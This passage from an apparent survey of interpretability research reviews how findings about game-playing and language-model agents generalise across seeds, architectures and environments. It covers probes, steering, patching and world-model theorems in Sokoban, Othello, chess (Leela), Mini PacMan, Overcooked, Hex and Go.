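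The timing was very consistent. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. On average, the curves had a correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and to a higher peak. The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and different sizes had little in common beyond some preference for the middle layers.

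The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads direct their attention, not what the network uses them for. He deliberately chose an easy case, with one simple component and nearly identical networks, reasoning that if generalisation is possible anywhere, it should be possible there. Even so, the heads' locations varied from seed to seed, which is a reason not to expect "channel 55" or "a head in the twelfth layer" to identify the same component in a retrained agent.

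### When one network has several explanations

Comparing mechanisms across networks assumes that each network has one correct description. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

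Suppose a coin-seeking agent has two hidden units that each signal which side the coin is on, and the later layers need only one of them. The agent behaves normally if a researcher deletes either unit alone, so either could count as the circuit. Now suppose a second agent has only the second unit. A researcher who had chosen the first unit as the circuit would conclude that the agents work differently, while one who had chosen the second would conclude that they work the same way.

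A unit that is high only when both of its inputs are high computes AND if high means true. If low means true, the same unit with the same values computes OR, because it is true whenever at least one input is true.

A claim that two agents use the same mechanism needs to specify a level of description and a test. Two Sokoban agents may both extend paths from boxes and targets even if no channel in one matches a channel in the other. One reasonable test is whether an explanation of the first network correctly predicts the effects of interventions in the second. Agreement between descriptions is weaker evidence, because researchers who apply the same two direction concepts to every Sokoban network will describe every network in terms of directions, and the similarity may come partly from the concepts.

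### Features that match only after a rotation

Shuffling the coin-seeking agent's activations made its probe useless but left its behaviour unchanged. Transformers allow a more thorough rearrangement, because their layers pass information along a shared set of activations called the residual stream. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it to match, the network's outputs stay the same.

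Suppose one network represents "the coin is on the left" as (2, 0), and another represents it as (0, 2), the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 2 on the first network and 0 on the second. Rotating the second network's activations back by 90 degrees makes the probe output 2 there too.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that separately trained transformers differ in roughly this way. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed of the 70-million-weight Pythia model and applied it to the other eight. The measure was explained variance, which works like r² in the AlphaZero study and turns negative when a reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average. Without a correction, the average ran from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was negative from the third layer on. McCann then ran both networks on the same text and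 fitted the rotation R that brings their activations closest together:

R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

where A₁ and A₂ hold the two networks' activations, one row per token. After this single correction, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

This is limited evidence about individual features. In a smaller transformer that McCann also studied, an autoencoder reconstructed random noise that had the same averages and correlations as real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. The rotated activations scored 0.98 to 0.99. A high score may therefore mean mainly that the two sets of activations have the same overall shape. A stricter measure is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both Pythia networks. The average correlation rose from below 0.1 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so the features do match, but only partly.

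Another result is hard to reconcile with the main claim. McCann reports that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, but also that the feature directions of autoencoders trained on different seeds nearly coincide without any rotation, with an average best-match cosine above 0.9. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among a few thousand directions should have a cosine of around 0.2 or less. McCann's explanation is that only the encoder is misaligned, but the conflict remains because the decoder has to reconstruct the same rotated activations.

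If something like the rotation account is right, tools that depend on a network's internal coordinates need a map between networks to carry over. These include probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Activation patching needs no map because it compares a network with itself, and neither do the concept labels, which come from the environment. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it on another network, but the only evidence McCann offers is that unrotated vectors misfire. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, translated steering vectors usually did worse than translated probes.

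The argument could apply to Leela and Othello-GPT, which are transformers. It doesn't apply directly to the Sokoban, CoinRun and maze networks, because their layers apply a non-linear function to each channel separately. Mixing the channels by a rotation would therefore change what the network computes, although reordering them would not.

### A theorem about every sufficiently capable agent

All the arguments so far generalise from examined networks to unexamined ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, avoid this step by proving a result about all agents that perform well enough, whatever their networks look like. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Othello-GPT's board representation would not count, because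 it captures the current state and not what happens next.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the full state. Every state can be reached from every other. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.
- The agent accepts goals, and the goal and the history so far determine its action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals such as "eventually reach state s and take action a there", or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
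- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The number δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

The extraction procedure works by having the agent bet on an outcome. Suppose that moving right from a certain icy square works with a probability of 0.7, and a researcher wants to learn this probability from the agent. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can start with action a, then try the icy move ten times and succeed at most k times, or it can start with action b, then try the move ten times and succeed more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

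| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |

As the researcher raises k from 0, an optimal agent switches from b to a at k = 7. It switches there only if the probability is between about 0.645 and 0.741, so the researcher now knows how the icy square behaves to within a few percentage points. More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect agent makes the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.4, for example, the agent may also choose b at k = 7, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. Repeating this procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

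If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.145, much looser than the range in the example because it has to hold in every case. Lowering it to 0.05 takes a depth of 169, or 337 if δ is 0.5. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate world model if it maintains its relative success rate on long enough goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that optimise only for the next step. The researchers prove that even optimal behaviour by such agents may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

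They tested a simplified procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the third condition and makes the bound useless. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions because the proof uses only the agent's choices. The same procedure works for a transformer, a convolutional network or a lookup table, and it doesn't need access to the weights. Richens and colleagues point out that probes and sparse autoencoders may need retraining whenever the agent or the environment changes.

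The goals, however, consist of states and actions, so asking an agent to "reach s, take a and arrive at s′" requires a list of the states and a way to recognise them. The procedure shows how the states are connected, but the researcher has to supply the states. For an agent that plays from images, someone would first have to decide which differences between images count as a different state, which is the same kind of choice as picking concepts for a probe.

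The theorem also doesn't cover the agents in the case studies. Most of them can pursue only one fixed objective. Unless one counts starting a new game as a move, Sokoban, chess and Othello violate the first condition, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, a captured piece doesn't return and a placed disc stays on the board. The researchers already know the transitions in these games exactly and want to find out how the network uses such knowledge. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its world model to plan.

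*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the environment. It also shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough. The states and actions are still given as fixed, finite sets.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how many agents could meet the third condition. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and decides only from the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse. No such agent can therefore keep its guarantee as goals get deeper, which is consistent with the original theorem because that theorem fixes a maximum depth. Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using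 goals that depend on that transition alone. Their algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so researchers can use it to audit an agent only where they already know how the environment behaves.

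## Repeating a study in the same environment with other agents and other positions

Weak universality predicts that networks with the same task, data and architecture will learn similar solutions. Researchers can test how widely this holds by keeping the environment and changing either the network or the positions they examine. Either test takes much less work than a study in a new environment, because the concepts, the labelling program and the test levels already exist.

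### Three more networks in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues repeated their Sokoban study on three other networks and describe the results as preliminary. Two are variants of the DRC(3,3). DRC(1,9) has a single layer that runs nine times before each move, and DRC(9,1) has nine layers that each run once. The third is a ResNet, a common design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It has 24 blocks and no memory, so it carries nothing over from one move to the next.

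| Network | Training moves | Unseen levels solved | Where probes read the agent's approach direction | Where probes read the box push direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 250 million | 97.3% | All three layers | All three layers |
| DRC(1,9) | 100 million | 84.9% | Its only layer | Its only layer |
| DRC(9,1) | 100 million | 94.2% | Layers 8 and 9 | Layers 6, 7 and 8 |
| ResNet | 250 million | Not reported | Best around layer 16 | Best around layer 10 |

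The researchers trained new probes for each network, using labels from that network's own play. In all three networks, probes that read a single square clearly beat the baseline, and widening them to a 3×3 patch added little. In DRC(9,1), this was true only of the layers in the table.

Five waiting steps at the start let DRC(9,1) solve an additional 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels. DRC(1,9) solved only an additional 0.8%, a gain too small to support much of a conclusion by itself. In both networks, the decoded plan became more accurate during the wait.

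The ResNet has no memory, so it computes the same thing each time it sees the same board and gains nothing from waiting. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for a plan that improves from layer to layer. They illustrate four levels, and in two of them the decoded box routes form a working solution by the tenth layer. In one of these two, the arrows decoded from the first layer send two boxes to the same target, and those from later layers send one of the boxes elsewhere. This resembles what the DRC(3,3) does from tick to tick, but four examples are weak evidence that the two agents share an algorithm.

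In both of the deeper networks, DRC(9,1) and the ResNet, the boxes' routes become readable, or most readable, in earlier layers than the agent's own steps, a pattern that three layers had been too few to reveal. Bush and colleagues suggest that the ResNet first works out where the boxes should go and then what the agent has to do to get them there.

### Layers that read well and layers that steer well

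The researchers reused their handmade levels, with a short route and a long one, for the interventions. In DRC(1,9), the probe vectors were very successful at changing the agent's path. They were less successful at changing the boxes' routes but still did much better than random vectors. In the other two networks, the researchers had to multiply the vectors by 4 to get good results.

The best layer for reading a concept was not always the best layer for changing it. In DRC(9,1), probes read the box routes slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions on the boxes worked far better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network represents the box plan accurately in layers 6 to 8 but changes it only in layer 6. If so, layer 8 holds a copy of the plan, and altering that copy doesn't change the plan itself.

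The mismatch was larger in the ResNet. Probes improved up to about layers 10 and 16, but interventions were very successful at layer 1. The researchers attribute this to the network forming a first plan at layer 1 and refining it afterwards. That first plan must be rough, because this network spreads information across the board only by convolution, so after one block each position can reflect only what is a few squares away. A vector added at layer 1 may therefore give the remaining 23 blocks misleading information from which they build a different plan, more than it edits a finished plan.

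A researcher who intervened only at the layer with the most accurate probe could have concluded that the ResNet hardly uses these concepts. Trying every layer avoids this mistake, but it also gives random vectors more chances to succeed, so the controls need to be tested at every layer too.

The finding carried over to all three networks, since each represents the two directions square by square and changes its behaviour when researchers alter those representations. The researchers had to remake the fitted tools, because each network needed its own probes and choice of layers, and two needed a different strength. They could reuse the concepts, the design of the one-square probe and the test levels.

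All four networks, however, keep the board's layout. The ResNet's grid stays 8×8 through the last block, with 32 activations per square, like the others. The comparison varied depth and memory but not this layout, which makes a one-square probe possible. Bush and colleagues expect some agents, such as fully connected networks that control simulated robots, to lack it. A probe for such a network would have to read a whole layer.

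They trained whole-layer probes only to test whether the DRC(3,3) stores a list of its upcoming moves, such as "left in two steps, up in three". They trained the probes to predict the move it would make 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes, but beat their baseline only by a small margin. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that this agent plans with such a list. An agent whose network has no board layout might be more likely to use one, but none of these repetitions tested that.

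### Seven language models that learn Othello

The Othello studies had examined one small language model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. These range from the smallest version of GPT-2 to models with 7 billion weights, and some have a separate component for reading the input. All of them learned the game. After training on nearly 24 million randomly generated games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

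Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with errors between 2.8% and 6.2%. On about 130,000 games played by humans, the error was 3.3–13.7% for one move and 21.9–37.2% for two. Earlier training on ordinary text often increased the error. With 20,000 random games, six of the seven models made more errors if they had been trained on text first.

Yuan and Søgaard compared the models directly rather than using probes, because a probe can pick up on accidental patterns and doesn't show how the whole representation is arranged. They ran two models on the same games, took the activations from each model's final layer, and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. They then measured the cosine similarity of the matched vectors, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. In a second version, they fitted the map without pairing activations from the same position. They trained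 it to make one model's activations indistinguishable from the other's to a separate network trained to tell them apart.

Across seven pairs of models and both kinds of games, similarity was 69–93% with matched positions and 73–97% without them. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026), a later study of Othello models, cites their work as a sign that the board finding is robust across architectures.

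The scores support a weaker conclusion than that. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, such models still made an illegal prediction 24–38% of the time, so they either lacked a reliable picture of the board or didn't use it reliably. Their activations might agree because they all record simpler things, such as how far the game has progressed and which squares are taken. Scores for untrained networks would help rule this out. Similarity was also sometimes higher without matched positions, as with Bart and T5 on human games (85% against 69%), which is odd because matched positions give the program more information.

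The study shows that many architectures can learn to play legally, and that a linear map brings their final activations fairly close together. It includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that the other models, like Othello-GPT, use a board representation to choose moves.

For the original Othello-GPT, the evidence has become stronger. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tests its probes against a harder baseline, which is what one could predict about the board if no disc ever changed colour. A probe gets credit only for the part of the remaining gap that it closes:

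share recovered = (probe's score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the baseline were 0.9, for example, a probe scoring 0.96 would recover 60% of the gap to a perfect score. On 1,000 new random games, a linear probe for the player's own and the opponent's discs scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of that gap. So the network must track discs changing colour, which is the hard part of following an Othello game.

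*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, a student project in CoinRun, changed the training algorithm instead of the architecture. Its heatmaps looked more focused for an agent rewarded for curiosity than for a more conventional one. Without interventions, the heatmaps don't show whether the two agents work differently.

### Longer lines of play in Leela

The other way to repeat a study is to keep the network and change the positions. Jenner and colleagues had found that Leela represents its second move in advance in certain chess puzzles, and that the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as Leela's first move. Cruz based a system for sorting puzzles on this observation, and extended the analysis to Leela's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh counting both players' moves).

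The system numbers the destination squares in order of appearance. In a 112 puzzle, the player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player's next move goes somewhere else. In a 123 puzzle, the three moves go to three different squares. Cruz then repeated the patching experiments on squares and attention heads for each group separately.

| Puzzle group | Destination squares | Attention heads with a strong effect |
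|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out |
| 111 | All three moves go to the same square | Two other heads, one layer earlier |
| 122 | The player's next move goes to the square the opponent just moved to | None |
| 123 | All three squares differ | None |

Even the strongest of these effects is moderate. Patching the singled-out head in 112 puzzles lowered the log odds by 0.73, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. In the other groups, patching this head had a smaller effect or almost none.

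Longer puzzles showed a similar pattern. The fifth move's square had a clear effect in most groups, but the effect was large in 11223 and barely visible in 11233. Cruz proposes that a future square matters most if the opponent's preceding reply captured the piece that had just moved, less if the last three destination squares all differ, and least if the player's future move lands where the opponent has just moved. This rule applies in roughly the same way to moves 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths. There are exceptions to the rule. In 12334 puzzles, for instance, the head carries information from the third move's square, although the rule predicts the fifth.

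The singled-out head has a larger effect when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer has a larger effect when it doesn't. By the seventh move, patching has little effect, and probes for that move's square are only slightly more accurate than probes on a randomly initialised network.

Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. This required positions in which Leela gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and is confident about how both lines continue. Of more than four million puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other, as one would expect if the two lines compete. The groups were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and Cruz says the results can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

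These results narrow the original finding without contradicting it. Leela does look ahead, but the claim that this head carries information about future moves back to the present move holds mainly for one kind of position. An average over all puzzles hides this because 112-type puzzles and their longer variants dominate the collection.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked at puzzles it fails and asked whether it had found the answer at some point in its computation.

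To do this, they needed to know which move the network favours at each layer. They used the logit lens, a technique that passes a middle layer's activations directly to the network's output stage. In Leela, they set the contributions of the later layers to zero but kept the rescaling steps between them, which the output stage depends on. The output from each layer can then be used to play chess. In a tournament, the version that stops one layer early had a rating of 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

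With this tool, the researchers found many "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. To compare these with solved puzzles, they applied Jenner and colleagues' filters for puzzles that probably require calculation, which left 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela could finish the combination once it was started, meaning that it gave each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability after the earlier correct moves had been played.

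To test whether look-ahead fails in the forgotten puzzles, the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them, measuring changes in the small probability that Leela still gave to the correct move. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. Cutting the single connection that carries information from this square to the first move's square lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, much as in solved ones. In one example, the correct move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, although probes on untrained networks also did worse on the forgotten ones.

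Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally here, but their evidence that it produces the lost solution is less complete. They tested forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the move must have had other support, either from look-ahead through other connections or from simpler pattern recognition.

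**What replaces the solution?** In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. This suggested to the researchers that late layers favour safety. They tested the idea with Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they computed the average change in a score over all legal moves, weighted by the probability that the layer gives each move:

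preference = Σ (probability of move × change in the concept's score)

Suppose one move improves king safety by 10 points and another reduces it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 7 − 6 = 1. If the next layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, its preference is 9 − 2 = 7, a shift towards safety. In Leela, the late layers raised the preference for a safe king and for reducing the opponent's threats.

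The researchers then steered against this shift. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases a given preference, averaged it over ordinary positions, and pushed the activations the opposite way. They chose the best setting on a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles and applied it in the second-to-last layer, where it reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network. On that collection, Leela solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

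This is good evidence that caution in the last layers makes Leela fail these puzzles. It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovers a solution an earlier layer had already found, because with the same setting Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so making the network bolder should help with puzzles in general.

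The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the training search, whose results Leela learned to copy, favored the quiet moves itself. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so training would have pushed Leela toward the correct move if these positions had come up. Forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, although the patching and steering experiments cover only one network.

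### What the choice of positions conceals

Selecting solved puzzles was reasonable for finding out whether Leela looks ahead at all, but it meant that the winning line and Leela's choice always agreed in the sample. Inferring from this that Leela plays a winning line whenever it represents one would often have been wrong for the forgotten puzzles, which make up 27% of the two sets combined. The game, the network and the look-ahead mechanism are the same in those puzzles. Researchers can therefore find a real mechanism, and find it again in thousands of new positions, without being able to predict what the agent will do throughout its own environment.

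To predict the agent's move, researchers would also need to know what else influences it and which influence is strongest in a given position. Leela plays about 600 rating points worse without its final layer, so the last layers can't be dismissed as just a source of errors. In Sokoban, too, the results of steering the agent's path depended heavily on whether it was walking freely or pushing a box. Both cases are a reason to sample positions from ordinary play, including the agent's failures, before treating a mechanism as an explanation of its behaviour.

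## Moving a method to a new environment

How much of a study carries over to a new environment depends partly on how its findings are worded. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) splits the Sokoban study's findings into a checklist of separate claims. Some could be true of any agent, such as that it represents consequences several steps ahead or that its plan improves as it computes. Others mention the cell states of one type of network, or boxes and targets, for which a researcher has to find substitutes in a game without boxes.

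### From Sokoban to Pac-Man

Bush and colleagues moved their own method to a new environment, Mini PacMan, with results they call "very preliminary". The agent moves through a 13×13 maze, eating the food on every open square while ghosts chase it. When it steps onto one of four power pills, the ghosts flee, and it can eat them for the next 20 turns. Once all the food is gone, a new level begins with a refilled maze and new ghosts. The episode ends when a ghost catches the agent or when the agent spends 500 steps on a level without finishing it.

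The researchers kept the DRC(3,3) design, the length of training and the small probes. The new game also has a grid, so the network's layout could match the board again. But their probes found little sign of Agent Approach Direction. This may be because a Sokoban agent never visits most squares, whereas this agent has to visit every square that still has food. It will therefore return to almost any open square eventually, perhaps after hundreds of steps and several detours around ghosts. The agent has little use for details of its route that far ahead and probably can't predict them.

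After experimentation, the researchers found two concepts that probes could read. Agent Approach 16 marks the squares the agent will visit within the next 16 steps, and Agent Approach Direction 16 adds the directions. A probe on a single square did well on Agent Approach 16, and widening it to a 3×3 patch added little, but widening helped a lot on Agent Approach Direction 16. The researchers don't know whether the network stores only the squares, each at its own position, or stores directions spread over neighbouring positions.

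The decoded plans were mostly connected paths that developed over time, as in Sokoban. They often led to a target, such as a pill or a ghost the agent could eat, and had no fixed length. Bush and colleagues therefore describe their concepts as "mere correlates" of what the agent plans with, and suggest this is why the probes scored relatively low.

A probe that reads an agent's plan perfectly can still get a mediocre score if the label is longer or shorter than the plan. Suppose the agent plans a route of 9 squares to a pill, the probe marks exactly those squares, and the label is the 16 different squares the agent visits in its next 16 steps. The probe finds 9 of the 16, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.56 and its F1 is 0.72. If the planned route has 24 squares instead, the probe marks 8 squares that are not in the label, and its F1 is 0.80.

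The researchers report no interventions on this agent, so it isn't clear whether it uses what the probes read.

### The risk of searching until a concept fits

Bush and colleagues don't say how many concepts they tried before these two. Trying several is a sensible way to explore a new game, but each extra attempt makes an eventual success less convincing. Suppose a concept the network lacks has a 5% chance of passing the researcher's test. If 20 such concepts are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

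Luck is probably the smaller problem here, because the test data covers about 6,000 moves with 169 squares each. A probe might also succeed by reading only how far each square is from the agent. The squares an agent will visit within 16 steps are all close to it, so a probe could make a fair guess even if the network stored nothing but this distance at each square. The baseline probe can't do this, since it sees only one square or a 3×3 patch of the raw board and usually can't tell where the agent is. This problem matters less in Sokoban, where the labels cover the rest of the episode. A researcher who keeps shortening the time limit until the probes succeed may end up with a concept that requires hardly any planning.

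*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Similar false discoveries occur in interpretability, where probing, attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

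For Mini PacMan, one alternative explanation is that the network stores only distances. Researchers could test this by giving a baseline probe each square's distance from the agent and counting only the improvement that the probe on the activations makes over that baseline. They could also list every concept they tried, pick one using the first agent, and test it once on a second agent trained from scratch. Mazes with two routes to a pill would allow interventions like those in Sokoban. None of these checks requires knowing the agent's true concept in advance.

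### Reading a partner's intention

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) tried to extend the Sokoban method from an agent's own plans to its beliefs about a partner. The paper is an informal report by one researcher, with far fewer checks than the Sokoban study. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9×7 grid, and three corridors lead up to three goals. Each agent receives its own goal as an input but not its partner's. If both enter a narrow passage at the same time, they collide and lose reward.

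Cao kept the linear probes and a slightly modified DRC(3,3) network but probed for a new concept, which corridor the partner is heading for. The probe's macro F1 was 0.344 at the start of an episode, about the same as guessing among three corridors, and rose to 0.903 by the fifth step.

Cao failed to change the agent's longer-term behaviour by adding the probe's weight vectors to its cell state during play. The vectors did slightly change the next-move probabilities, but only the one for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35. The proposed explanation is that the policy doesn't use the direction the probe finds, which would fit what Sadeghi and Becker found in language models.

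A simpler explanation is that there was no belief to change. The agent can see its partner, and after a few steps the partner's position reveals much about where it is going. A network that only tracked this position could produce the same rise in F1, and Cao reports no baseline probe on the raw observation that would rule this out. Even a real belief might have had little effect, because the agent's own goal determines which corridor it takes. Expecting the partner elsewhere could at most make the agent wait or hurry.

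Cao also points out that both agents ran on the same weights, so an intention could be readable because of this sharing rather than because one agent inferred it from watching the other. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that shared weights can count as a form of communication between agents. They call interpretability work on such systems "anecdotal" and ask for stricter evaluation, including tests in situations the agents weren't trained on.

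### A board compressed into 64 numbers

Cao next tried Sokoban with two players. Levels designed for one player were usable, but one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner to avoid penalties, so there was no cooperation to study.

The project then moved to Overcooked, a game in which players cook and serve onion soup together. Cao used agents that other researchers had already trained. Their network compresses the 5×5 board into 64 numbers before passing them to its memory. None of these numbers corresponds to a particular square, so Cao could not use the one-square probe and instead added the weight vector for a concept involving dishes to the activations. The team's score dropped by 20 points, but Cao could not tell what had gone wrong because the vector didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it.

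Cao concludes that current techniques need a network whose hidden state maps directly onto the squares of the board, but the Othello studies suggest that this is too strong. Othello-GPT has no board layout either, and researchers could still read each square by fitting a separate probe to all 512 activations. Someone could do the same for the 25 squares in Overcooked, although 64 numbers may be too few to hold every square's contents.

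The concepts would still have to come from knowledge of the game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which also uses Overcooked, relies on a predefined list of intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. It trains a separate network to predict these intentions from observations, using labels from the environment. The method therefore doesn't depend on the layout of the agent's own network, but it also doesn't show what that network represents.

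### The same procedure in chess and Hex

An older example of successful probing without a board layout comes from the board game Hex. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex. McGrath and colleagues were working on chess at the same time, so neither team was adapting the other's method, but both arrived at much the same procedure.

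In Hex, played here on a 9×9 board, two players take turns filling cells. Each player owns two opposite edges and wins by connecting them with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move or leave the board. Chess concepts such as king safety, pins and passed pawns have no equivalent in Hex, so the researchers instead used nine patterns from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which a player's two pieces are separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other.

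| Part of the study | Chess | Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Stockfish's scores and 116 hand-written functions | Nine patterns from players' guides |
| Positions | Taken from human games | 2,500 generated boards per concept |
| Probes | Linear, one for each concept and layer | Linear, one for each concept and layer |
| Comparison | Raw input, and random numbers as labels | Shuffled boards |
| Test of whether the agent can use the concept | None | 100 constructed boards per concept |

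For the comparison, Lovering and colleagues rearranged the contents of the cells in the same way on every board. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, but cells that used to touch may now be far apart, so the pattern should mean nothing to a network that has learned Hex. They scored each concept by subtracting the probe's accuracy on shuffled boards from its accuracy on real ones, and most scores were clearly positive.

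The network's weights also reflected the board's structure. The first layer has a list of weights for each cell, but the design doesn't specify which cells are neighbours. After about three quarters of training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. Researchers may therefore be able to recover a board layout from a network that wasn't built with one.

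To test whether the agent could use a pattern, the researchers constructed positions that it wins only if it handles the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it could win with all the patterns that help to connect pieces. It did worse with cells that can no longer affect the result, and still played pointless moves there in 25% of the tests. Because these tests don't alter the activations, they show that the agent can act on a pattern, but not that it does so through the representation the probe detects. Lovering and colleagues leave that question to later work.

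One finding may hold in both Hex and chess. In Hex, probes work best in the final layers for patterns that win immediately, and in the middle layers for patterns that matter only later in the game. Lovering and colleagues see something similar in the chess results, where check is easiest to detect in later layers than those where material imbalance is easiest to detect. This is only a hint, because they sorted the chess concepts into short-term and long-term ones informally, while looking at the published graphs.

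### Matching clusters between Go agents

Pravetz avoided having to rewrite a concept list by using clusters of activations, which require no labels. The attempt to move one Go agent's small policy to another agent depends on matching their clusters. Each agent's network turns a position into 128 numbers, and the centre of a cluster is the average of these numbers over all the positions in it. For every cluster i of the first agent and j of the second, Pravetz computes how closely the directions of the two centres agree:

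S(i, j) = cos(μᵢ, νⱼ)

where μᵢ and νⱼ are the centres. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. With two clusters per agent, the similarities might look like this:

| | Second agent's cluster 1 | Second agent's cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's cluster 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| First agent's cluster 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Matching the most similar pair first, at 0.9, leaves only the pair at 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead chooses the pairs at 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 1.5. Without further training, what the first agent's small policy learned for its cluster 1 then applies to the second agent's cluster 2, and what it learned for its cluster 2 applies to the second agent's cluster 1.

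Two of the three agents learned through the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and DQN, and the third learned by imitating the Go program that also served as the opponent. A random player beats this program in 3.5% of games.

| Small policy from | Clusters from | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | DQN agent | 76.4% |
| PPO agent | DQN agent | 69.5% |
| DQN agent | PPO agent | 49.8% |
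| Imitation agent | PPO agent | 41.5% |
| DQN agent | Imitation agent | 38.7% |
| PPO agent | DQN agent, without matching | 9.2% |
| PPO agent | Imitation agent | 0% |

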